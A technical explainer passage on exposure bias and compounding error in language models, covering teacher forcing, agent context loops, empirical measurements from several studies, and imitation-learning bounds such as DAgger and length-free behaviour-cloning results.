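# Exposure bias and self-conditioning: how language models are affected by their own earlier errors

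## How a language model learns from given text and writes from its own

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the text a language model continues during training and the text it continues in use, together with the resulting loss of quality. For most of its training, a model continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues a growing stretch of its own writing, and any mistake it makes remains in the text it uses for later predictions. Self-conditioning is a narrower effect, named more recently, in which a model's earlier errors in the text make it more likely to err again. Both effects matter mainly for long outputs, and so for agents, which are programs that let a language model work through a task over many steps, often with nobody correcting it in between.

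### Tokens and probabilities

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German title of 12 words that splits into 27 tokens. The tokens before the one being predicted are called the context, or prefix. In the textbook's example, a model given the prefix "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A neural network computes these probabilities from the prefix and its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of parameters.

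A predictor of single tokens also fixes the probability of a whole text. Suppose that "all" comes next, and that the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of the two-token continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a response of *n* tokens, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, after a prompt *p*, the same multiplication runs on to the end:

$$P(r_1, \ldots, r_n \mid p) = P(r_1 \mid p) \times P(r_2 \mid p, r_1) \times \cdots \times P(r_n \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{n-1})$$

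This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) conclude from this that, for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor can reproduce it. If a model had all these conditional probabilities right, the text it wrote would follow the same distribution as the text it learned from, and there would be no exposure bias. Real models only approximate these probabilities, so the prefixes they were trained on matter.

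### Training: the prefix comes from the text

To train a model is to look for parameters that make the training text as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of the chain rule turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with and has its maximum in the same place. With θ standing for the parameters, the quantity to maximise is

$$\log P_\theta(r_1, \ldots, r_n \mid p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

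Every *r* to the right of the bar is a token of the training text, so the sum does not depend on what the model would have written on its own. Maximising the likelihood of a text therefore consists of a long series of separate prediction tasks. In each one, the model receives the true tokens up to some point and must put as much probability as it can on the true next token.

The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. In the example above, the penalty is 0.82 if the text continues with "all", which the model gave a probability of 0.44, and 2.53 if it continues with "that", which the model gave 0.08. The training program averages these penalties over many positions and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average. At the next position, Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model again receives the correct sequence, whatever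 it predicted before. They compare the procedure to a guessing game that goes back to Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden passage word by word and learns the right word after each miss, so that every new guess starts from a correct text.

This is called teacher forcing. The term comes from *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser on networks that feed their own output back in as input. The technique replaces the network's actual output with the correct value, the "teacher signal", wherever one exists, and uses that value in the computation that follows. It was already common when Williams and Zipser named it. For a language model, the training text supplies the teacher signal.

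"True" here means only "as it appears in the training text". Web pages contain false statements and incorrect sums, so the prefixes a model trains on include many errors, some followed by a correction and many not. But other writers made those errors, and the model is trained on whatever followed them on the page. Teacher forcing never requires the model to continue after a mistake of its own.

### Generation: the prefix comes from the model

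To write, a model needs no new ability. The program around it runs the network on the prompt, picks one token according to the probabilities that come out, appends that token to the prefix and runs the network again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. With hats to mark the tokens that the model wrote, each step is a draw

$$\hat r_i \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid p, \hat r_1, \ldots, \hat r_{i-1})$$

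The condition to the right of the bar is the same as in the training formula, except for the hats. Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that debates about next-token prediction conflate the two procedures. They use "autoregressive" only for the second, in which the model's outputs become its inputs.

The usual way to pick a token is sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44 times in a hundred and "that" 8 times. Always taking the most likely token gives flat and repetitive text. Pure sampling picks an odd token fairly often, because the vocabulary holds so many of them at any given point that their small probabilities add up. Most systems therefore adjust a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. In the four-word example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44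 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. A lower temperature makes odd draws rarer, but it doesn't help when the most likely token is itself wrong.

The basic generation loop has no step that removes a bad token, whatever caused it. A model can write "no, that should be 11" and continue from the right figure, but the wrong one stays in the prefix.

### A running sum that goes wrong

Suppose the prompt lists the numbers 4, 7, 5 and 9 and asks for the running total after each. The correct totals are 4, 11, 16 and 25. Assume each total is a single token and the model makes only one addition error, at the second step, where it puts most of its probability on 12 instead of 11. The two procedures then go as follows.

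| Step | Number to add | Totals in the prefix, training | True next total | Totals in the prefix, generation | Total the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | none | 4 | none | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 4 | **12** |
| 3 | 5 | 4, 11 | 16 | 4, **12** | 17 |
| 4 | 9 | 4, 11, 16 | 25 | 4, **12**, 17 | 26 |

Training and generation are the same up to the second step, where the model answers 12 instead of 11. In training, the model is penalized for the error, but the third exercise still starts from the correct numbers, 4, 11. In generation, the 12 stays in the text. The model correctly adds 5 to it and gets 17, but the total should be 16. The last answer is also off by one because of the same error.

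Instead of adding 5 to 12, a model could go back to the listed numbers, work out 4 + 7 + 5 afresh and write 16. It could also make a second slip that it would not have made after 4, 11. If the training text held only correct running sums, the prefix 4, 12 never followed this prompt there, so training never scored the model on what to write after it. What the model writes then depends on how its learning carries over from prefixes that did occur. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the usual worry about exposure bias, that the gap between correct prefixes in training and self-written ones in use can set off a cascade of errors. The table shows one slip and its arithmetical consequences, not a cascade, and we would have to measure real models to find out whether they do worse.

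### The stages of training

Developers train a current model in several stages, and teacher forcing belongs to the earlier ones.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity.

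Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, uses the same token-by-token prediction on instructions paired with good responses, but counts the penalty only on the response tokens. People or another model wrote these responses, so the model still learns to predict each token from given text rather than from its own output.

In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes whole responses itself. A scoring rule rewards them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may reflect which of two answers people preferred, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. The prefixes consist of the model's own tokens rather than given text, as they would in teacher forcing, and this is the difference that matters for exposure bias.

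Thinking models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning with such checks, to write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is ordinary generated text that joins the context token by token, so the answer depends on it just as it depends on the prompt.

### Agents

Jurafsky and Martin define an agent as a language model that can act in the world by calling other programs, such as a search engine, a calendar or a database. The model writes each call as text. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model continues writing from there.

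Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out a design that became popular, a loop of thought, action and observation. Before its action at step *t*, the agent has the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each *o* is an observation, meaning something the environment returned, and each *a* is an action. Yao and colleagues then widened the set of actions to include thoughts, stretches of free text in which the model plans, keeps track of progress or draws something out of an observation. A thought leaves the environment untouched and brings back no observation. All it does is lengthen the context. A mistaken thought can therefore do harm only through what the model goes on to write with that thought in front of it.

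One of their examples asks which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was made for. The model writes a thought about what to look up, then searches an online encyclopedia for "Apple Remote". The page mentions a program called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" fails and returns a list of similar titles. The model writes that it should try "Front Row (software)", searches for that, and answers that the keyboard's function keys also work. By then the context holds the question, the model's four thoughts, its searches and three replies from the encyclopedia. One of those replies is the list of similar titles, which the environment returned in response to the model's own search term.

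Commercial software agents build their contexts in the same way on a larger scale. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, item by item. The prompt starts with a system message, definitions of the available tools and general instructions, followed by notes on file permissions and the current folder, and then the user's request, in this case for a diagram in a project's README file. The model produces some reasoning and a command to print the file. Codex runs the command and appends the reasoning, the command and the file's contents to the prompt before calling the model again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Each item is labeled with its role, but the network receives the developers' instructions, the user's words, the model's own text and the output of programs as a single sequence of tokens.

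A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, but a model's context window, the number of tokens it can take in at once, is limited. When the record of earlier steps passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. In an early version of Codex, the shorter record contained a summary that the model wrote, so later steps relied on the model's own account of earlier ones.

The full record of one run is called a trajectory. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) represents it as a repeating sequence of observation, reasoning and action that continues until the run ends and a reward marks success or failure. In this formulation, each new observation is a function of the previous observation and the action just taken. In the running sum example, the four numbers in the prompt stayed the same whatever the model wrote. An agent that edits the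 wrong file, however, changes the project as well as adding a wrong statement to its context, and every later observation of that project reflects the error.

Yao and colleagues reported one pattern of this sort in their first experiments, which used PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, with a handful of examples in its prompt. They read a random sample of failed runs on a question-answering test and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning. This category included a frequent error in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. The 47% combines these loops with other reasoning errors. It also does not show whether the repeated text caused the next repetition or the model was merely stuck on a question it could not answer.

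## Exposure bias: what the mismatch is and how much harm it was found to do

The term "exposure bias" covers two claims. The first, which nobody disputes, is that under teacher forcing a model never has to continue a prefix it wrote itself. The second is that its output gets worse as a result. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) divides this second claim into the idea that self-written prefixes do some harm and the stronger idea that the harm grows along the text. Both need measurement, and the groups that tried it between 2019 and 2022 got different answers. Their models were tiny by present standards, and one of the best-known tests used a model with 117 million parameters.

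### Is the training objective at fault?

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that teacher forcing has the right training objective, although the word "bias" suggests otherwise. When the aim is to maximize the probability of the training text, the chain rule gives the text's log-probability as a sum of terms, each conditioned on the true prefix. If a developer replaces those prefixes with the model's own tokens, the sum is no longer the log-probability of the text. Schmidt noted that a model trained with teacher forcing can match the training distribution if it has enough capacity.

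He and colleagues also pointed out that maximising likelihood is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the data and the distribution from which the model samples. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training therefore does optimise the distribution of the text that the model will write.

Training, however, computes that divergence only on prefixes from the data. Let ℓ(*s*) be the distance between the true next-token probabilities after a prefix *s* and the model's probabilities. Let *D*(*t*) be the average of ℓ at position *t* when the prefixes come from the data, and *S*(*t*) the average when the model wrote them itself. Teacher forcing minimises the sum of the *D*(*t*), but *S*(*t*) is what matters when the model is used. A model with a small *D*(*t*) may still have a large *S*(*t*), depending on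 how well it generalises to prefixes that the data did not contain.

Schmidt concluded that exposure bias is a failure to generalise, and that people usually judge this failure by some unstated measure other than likelihood. A reader can immediately tell a good new sentence from a garbled one, but likelihood on a test set doesn't reflect the difference because neither sentence occurs in the test set.

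In *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a reason to expect models to produce unfamiliar prefixes. Training minimizes the forward KL divergence, which penalizes a model heavily for giving very little probability to text that people write, and much less for giving probability to text that they don't. A model that cannot fit the data exactly therefore spreads its probability too widely and sometimes writes prefixes unlike any it has seen.

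*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) studies small "student" models that learn from a larger "teacher". It defines exposure bias as the student's average loss on its own prefixes minus its average loss on the teacher's. The paper proves an upper limit on this difference, assuming that the student is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the teacher to produce any given prefix. This assumption comes close to ruling out the problem, since it fails if the student can produce even one prefix that the teacher would never write.

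### Swapping the prefix

If self-written prefixes do harm, a model should write better after a human prefix than after its own. Tianxing He and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) that they had trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. Each trial opened with 20 words of real text, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words that was either real or written by the model. The model then wrote 20 more words. The researchers scored those words with BLEU, which checks how many short word sequences also occur in reference texts, and divided the score after human prefixes by the score after self-written ones.

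A ratio well above 1 would have confirmed the harm. Measured with BLEU, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. Four other measures gave similar results, and only one of them, a measure of diversity, rose with prefix length, from 1.002 to 1.008.

BLEU can give a high score to a fluent continuation that ignores its prefix, so He and colleagues also estimated the ratio *S*(*t*)/*D*(*t*) directly. This requires the true next-token probabilities, which nobody has for English. They therefore treated one trained model as the true distribution, generated a training set from it and trained a smaller model on that set. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.03, with no upward trend.

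A toy example from the same paper shows how a large ratio could arise. Suppose a language consists of two-letter strings of A and B, all four equally common. A model starts 90% of its strings with A, and its prediction of the second letter is off by 0.4 after A and exact after B. Half of the real strings start with A, so the average error is 0.2 on real prefixes and 0.36 on the model's own, a ratio of 1.8. He and colleagues doubted that likelihood training would produce such a model, because they expected a model to generate mostly the kind of prefix it has learned best. If it predicts better after B, it was probably trained on more strings that start with B, so it should also generate B more often as the first letter.

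The measures did respond to real damage. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the human prefix, the BLEU ratio rose to between 1.06 and 1.10 and the direct ratio to almost 1.9. When they replaced 30% of the words at random, quality fell by about 10%. The damage also faded as the model continued writing, whereas in a cascade it would have grown. They called this self-recovery.

Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations of the longest prefixes at 3.61 for human-written prefixes and 3.59 for model-written ones. The gap was wider for consistency with the context, 3.93 against 3.80, but raters will find any continuation less consistent with a muddled prefix.

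Xu and colleagues had reported a clear effect. They had a small LSTM, an older type of network, complete news sentences. As the prefixes got longer, its output worsened faster when they came from test sentences than when they came from training sentences. But people had written both sets of prefixes, so no prefix contained the model's own text. As He and colleagues rightly objected, this experiment measures the ordinary gap between seen and unseen data.

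### Adding up the error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, approached the question through imitation learning, the field that trains a program to copy an expert's actions. For a language model, the prefix is the situation and the next token is the action. A program that has only seen the situations an expert gets into may, after one wrong action, face a situation it knows nothing about, act badly there too and drift further off. To find out whether this happens in text, Arora and colleagues added up the loss along the model's own writing and compared it with the loss along real text:

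$$\text{excess error up to length } l = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} S(t) - \sum_{t=1}^{l} D(t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{l} D(t)}$$

The result is zero if self-written prefixes are no harder than real ones. If it rises with *l*, errors accumulate.

They applied the formula to the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with KL divergence as the loss. As a substitute for the expert, they used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. The model continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens up to a length of 512. Excess error grew roughly in proportion to length, so total error grew faster than length. The size of the excess depended heavily on the method used to pick tokens.

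| Way of picking tokens | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token (greedy) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, keeping the 5 likeliest partial texts | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that hold 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

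Human text scored 0.03 on the same repetition measure. Elsewhere the paper puts the figure for greedy decoding above 70%. One continuation produced with greedy decoding kept repeating "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans".

Arora and colleagues described the growth of total error as near-quadratic, but the measured growth is milder than that term suggests. An excess of 61% means total error is 1.61 times what it would be without accumulation, compared with 512 times in the theoretical worst case for a 512-token text.

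The last row of the table also fits poorly with the usual account, in which one error leads to the next. A temperature above 1 makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, so it should cause more cascades of errors, yet it gave the least excess error. Arora and colleagues suggested that some randomness steers the model away from bad stretches of text by keeping it from always picking the most likely token. If so, they were mostly measuring GPT-2's tendency to fall into loops.

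They also explained why the problem could go unnoticed. Developers usually judge a language model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts given text and depends only on *D*(*t*). In these experiments, perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the average error on real prefixes (0.9997) but only loosely with the error per token on the model's own text (0.40).

### Why the two results differ

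Arora and colleagues found 25 to 70% excess error, compared with 0 to 3% for He and colleagues. Arora and colleagues criticised earlier tests, including the one by He and colleagues, for using an informal definition. That can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because the two groups computed nearly the same thing. The direct ratio that He and colleagues estimated, minus one, is the excess error at a single position.

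Decoding accounts for part of the gap. He and colleagues only used sampling, either from the whole vocabulary or from the 40 most likely words, whereas the highest figures in the table come from greedy decoding and beam search. Those two methods produce text unlike the training data even when the model's probabilities are good, because people do not always write the most likely word. But plain sampling still gave 39%.

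Length also matters, because He and colleagues stopped at prefixes of 60 words, or about 100 in some variants. If the excess error rises linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be only about 5% at token 60. That is much closer to their result, and an increase that small would be hard to detect as a trend.

The two groups' losses also differ in that KL divergence, unlike the distances He and colleagues used, has no maximum value. Under KL divergence, a few prefixes can therefore outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones if the model gives almost no probability to a next token that is likely under the expert.

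The least noticed difference is in what the studies used as the ground truth. In the direct test by He and colleagues, the model was trained on text drawn from the same distribution it was later compared with. The GPT-2 model that Arora and colleagues tested had not been trained on their Wikipedia text, and the reference was a related model with some further training. A prefix that repeats one sentence ten times is unusual input for the reference model too, so a large loss there shows that the two models' predictions differ, but not that the reference model's predictions are right.

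So the low figure applies to short, sampled text, and the high one to several hundred tokens of text from a weak model, especially when the program always picks the most likely token. Neither experiment inserted a specific mistake to see whether another would follow.

### Hallucination in translation

A translation model receives the source sentence as input at every step, so Schmidt expected its own earlier words to matter less. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that they can still matter a good deal. They trained a German-to-English model on medical texts and tested it on medical texts, legal and IT texts, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers checked the translations for hallucinations, meaning output that is at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, such as "Do not drive or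 use machines" for a Koran verse about people who deny the truth. They found hallucinations in 1 to 2% of the medical translations and 33 to 35% of the others.

Wang and Sennrich then compared the probabilities that the model assigned, token by token, to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation was more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so once the model had started the wrong sentence, the later tokens did not make that sentence less likely relative to the correct translation. On medical texts, the correct opening was far more probable than the wrong one, and the model seldom started the wrong sentence.

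They also continued training with a method that samples whole translations from the model and rewards the better ones, so that the model learns from its own prefixes. (The section "Training a model on its own outputs" covers such methods.) Hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects fell from 33% to 26% in one version of the model and from 35% to 29% in another. In the first version, the BLEU score on those subjects rose from 11.2 to 12.0, but the score on medical texts, which were familiar to the model, barely changed, from 58.9 to 58.8, so a test on familiar text alone would have missed the benefit.

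This is good evidence that relying too much on earlier output can do harm when the input is strange. It is weaker evidence of how much of the harm comes from teacher forcing. The new training method changed the reward as well as the prefixes, so either change could have produced the gain, and most of the hallucinations remained. Wang and Sennrich wrote only that exposure bias was "partially to blame".

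### When teacher forcing fails on a correct prefix

Teacher forcing can also stop a model from learning a task at all, and this failure does not depend on self-written prefixes. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a puzzle in which several chains of numbered points lead away from a common starting point. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the start and the goal, which is the end of one chain. The model has to write out the path from start to goal.

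During training, the model sees the correct path so far, so it can predict almost every next point by finding the link that leads on from the last one. Only the first point after the start requires it to work out which chain ends at the goal. Once the model has mastered this shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later points and has to learn how to pick the right chain from that first point alone.

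Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a large GPT-2, and a Mamba network, which has a different design, on up to 200,000 puzzles. The models fitted the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same kind they chose the first point at random, so with five chains they were right about one time in five. When the researchers had the models write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, even models trained from scratch could solve the task, because only one link leads back from each point.

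A model with exposure bias predicts well after true prefixes and worse after its own. Here the model already predicts badly after a true prefix, before it has made any errors of its own, so correcting its earlier output would not help.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the recent measurements come from distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the GPT-2 experiment in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*. They had a small Qwen2.5 model begin solutions to 200 math problems and cut it off after 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens. A student trained on the teacher's solutions in the ordinary way then continued, and its excess error rose with the length of the prefix. The error stayed level for a student whose training gave less weight to teacher tokens to which it assigned low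 probability.

The student wrote the prefixes in this test before it was trained, so the trained student was not, strictly speaking, continuing its own text. The accuracy figures still support the same conclusion. On competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 60.2% with a good prompt and no training, 58.0% after ordinary training, and 62.6% after the corrected version. On school problems with shorter solutions, the correction did not help (83.0% against 83.5%).

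Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, used a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters and much larger teachers. They compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own reasoning with those after the teacher's reasoning, and found that the two diverged more as the text grew longer. They attributed this to exposure bias, but two solutions to the same problem naturally diverge as they go on, so any reader would expect different words after each. The teacher's predictions diverged in the same way, though it had neither trained on the student's mistakes nor been misled by its own. To show exposure bias, the comparison would also need to measure which continuations were wrong.

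*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported a widening gap between accumulated error on given prefixes and on self-written ones in small models that take in images and text. The effect also appears outside left-to-right generation. *MemDLM* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in the gaps over several rounds. The ratio of its loss on its own half-finished text to its loss on correct text with the same share of gaps rose steeply from round to round.

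*S²LMR* (2026) reports a contrary result for a system that searches a long document in several steps, each of which depends on the passages it has already picked. At the document length used in training, training on correct earlier picks or on predicted ones made little difference. On longer documents, the system trained on predicted picks did worse. The paper's explanation is that the correct passage usually scores far above the others, so a slightly wrong history seldom changes the choice. Choosing from a fixed list of passages is also a much more constrained task than writing.

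Strong versions of the claim still appear. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) warns that a model which drifts from its training data ends in "total logical collapse". Of the measurements above, only GPT-2's loops show anything like this. The measurements also don't cover the models that most people use. The students in the distillation papers had at most 4 billion parameters and came straight from training on a teacher's text. Large current models have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning, where they continue their own prefixes, so even the undisputed claim about training is only partly true of them.

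## Compounding error: what theory says about length

In the test by Arora and colleagues, GPT-2's total error grew faster than the length of its text. Before large language models existed, researchers in imitation learning had worked out why this can happen. They call the situation in which a program acts a *state*, so a language model's state is its prefix. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For a language model, the expert is whoever or whatever wrote the training text. Teacher forcing is a case of *behavior cloning*, which trains a learner to predict the expert's actions in the states the expert visited.

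Compounding error means that total error grows with length because early mistakes lead to situations where later mistakes are more likely. Theorists have derived losses that grow with the square of the length, grow in proportion to it, or do not depend on it. All these results are correct, and they differ because their assumptions differ.

### From one slip to a quadratic loss

Suppose a learner chooses a wrong action with probability *e* whenever it is in a state the expert would also reach. The task has *T* steps, and each wrong action adds one point to the loss. The expected loss depends on what happens after the first wrong action.

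In the worst case there is no way back, and the learner gets every later step wrong too. A slip at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 points. If *e* is small, the chance that the first slip comes at any particular step is roughly *e*, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{eT^2}{2}$$

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that is about 5 lost steps. If the learner instead recovers by the next step, each slip loses one step and the expected loss is *eT*, or 0.1 steps. The two learners are equally accurate on the expert's states, but one loses fifty times as much as the other. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the smaller loss to 0.2 and raises the larger one almost fourfold, to 19. Most real tasks lie in between. If a slip loses ten steps on average, the loss over 100 steps is about 1.

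Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that a loss of this order is the worst that can happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 e$$

where *J* is the expected total cost of a run and each step costs between 0 and 1. The factor of one half is missing because the bound charges every slip for the full *T* steps. It assumes nothing about the learner's behavior in states the expert never visits, so it has to allow for the worst.

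Some tasks really do produce a loss of this size. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen from 2006, in which the expected number of wrong outputs is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100 this comes to 4.7. The same formula describes a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which each should repeat the one before. One slip makes all later outputs wrong until a second slip corrects them. Each step still copies the previous output correctly 99.9% of the time, so step accuracy never falls. The running sum in the first section behaved the same way when the model correctly added 5 to a wrong total. Quadratic growth in wrong outputs is therefore not evidence that a model becomes less accurate at each step after a mistake. Self-conditioning is the further claim that it does, which has to be tested separately.

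The assumption that there is no way back is still in use. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding tokens to two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens can't undo an early error. The paper suggests the number of failed tests as a measure of distance for code. But a later line of a program can overwrite a wrong value and so reduce the number of failed tests, which breaks the assumption. (Whether success must fall exponentially with length, as this kind of reasoning suggests, is the subject of "Does a small error rate doom long outputs?")

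### Recoverability and DAgger

Ross and colleagues also derived a bound that grows only in proportion to length. Their proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Take a run in which the learner acts for the first *t* steps and the expert finishes the task, and then let the learner act for one step more. If the two would have chosen the same action at that step, nothing changes. If not, the expected cost rises by at most *u*, which is the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over right after it. After *T* replacements the learner performs the whole run, so

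$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,e'$$

where *e′* is the learner's error rate on the states that it reaches itself.

The number *u* measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. If a programming agent edits the wrong file, it can usually reverse the edit in a step or two, so *u* is small. If it deletes the only copy of a file, the rest of the run may be lost, in which case *u* is close to *T* and the bound is quadratic again.

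A small *u* isn't enough, though, because *u* measures the harm a mistake does if the expert takes over afterward, and in use the learner has to continue by itself. A learner trained only on the expert's states may have a low *e* and a high *e′*, because it was never shown how to recover from a mistake.

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") to bring *e′* down. It works as follows:

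1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the states and actions of those runs.
2. The learner performs the task, and the program records every state it reaches.
3. The expert says what it would have done in each of those states. The program adds the answers to the data, and the learner trains again on all of it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the version of the learner that does best on a validation test is the result.

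The expert may also take some of the actions in the early rounds, because a weak learner reaches states that a better one never will.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one version of the learner does worse than the expert by no more than *uTe*ₙ plus a constant. Here *e*ₙ is the lowest average error any single policy available to the learner could achieve on all the states collected. If no available policy can copy the expert both on course and off it, *e*ₙ is large and the guarantee is weak. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a car-racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It did better than earlier methods on both.

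DAgger needs an expert that can give the right action in any state. For text, the expert must be able to supply the next token at any point in a flawed draft. A larger language model can do this cheaply, which is the idea behind on-policy distillation (see "Training a model on its own outputs").

### A bound without length

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the gap between cloning from fixed data, with its quadratic loss, and querying the expert, with its linear loss, comes from how the older analysis measures error. The earlier results had seemed to show that only querying the expert could keep the loss from growing quadratically with length.

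The older bounds take the error rate *e* as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how much a learner loses after training on *n* complete runs by the expert. If training only counts wrong actions, the guaranteed error rate per step falls in proportion to 1/*n*, however long the runs are, and the quadratic bound applies to that rate. Language models train with the logarithmic loss described in the first section. Minimizing this loss maximizes the probability of whole sequences, so Foster and colleagues could apply a standard result on maximum likelihood to each sequence as a single object.

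They measured the distance between two distributions over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_{s} \left(\sqrt{P(s)} - \sqrt{Q(s)}\right)^2$$

This is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. Suppose the learner chooses from a class of *M* models, and one of them matches the expert exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2(\text{learner}, \text{expert}) \le \frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

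The length *T* does not appear in the formula. With a million models, 10,000 expert runs and δ = 0.05, the distance is at most 0.0034, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so the formula doesn't give a useful number for real networks, but it does show which quantities the distance depends on.

Foster and colleagues proved that the distance *D* limits how much reward the learner loses relative to the expert. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state and the total reward of a run lies between 0 and *R*, the learner earns at most 4*RD*² less than the expert. The main idea is that learner and expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever is in control. A run with a disagreement can lose at most *R*, however far the learner drifts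 afterwards.

This result is consistent with the quadratic bound. The older analysis keeps *e* fixed as *T* grows. The newer one fixes the number of expert runs, which limits the share of runs with a slip to the same level for any *T*, partly because longer runs contain more examples to learn from. In the earlier example, with *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, about 10% of runs contain a slip. If that share stays at 10% when *T* rises to 1,000, *e* must fall to about 0.0001. If recovery from a slip is impossible, the expected loss is then 0.0001 × 1,000²/2, or 50 steps out of 1,000, which is 5% of the run, the same as when *T* was 100.

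The result holds only if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each step, ln *M* grows in proportion to *T*, and the loss is again quadratic in *T* on tasks that give a reward at every step. Human writers are also not deterministic, and for an expert whose actions vary, the guaranteed loss falls only with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as much data. This loss still doesn't depend on length if the whole output receives one bounded score, such as right or wrong. If every step has its own reward, the learner may need a number of runs proportional to *T*².

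Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues proved that no method that queries the expert does better than cloning in general, even when mistakes are easy to repair. Such methods can do better on particular tasks. Their example is a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated pattern, but the second action can correct any first action. A cloning learner has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn only the correction.

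### Tests of the length-free bound

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with experts that were themselves neural networks. Each learner had the same architecture as its expert but started from random parameters, so some setting of its parameters would match the expert. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed the same.

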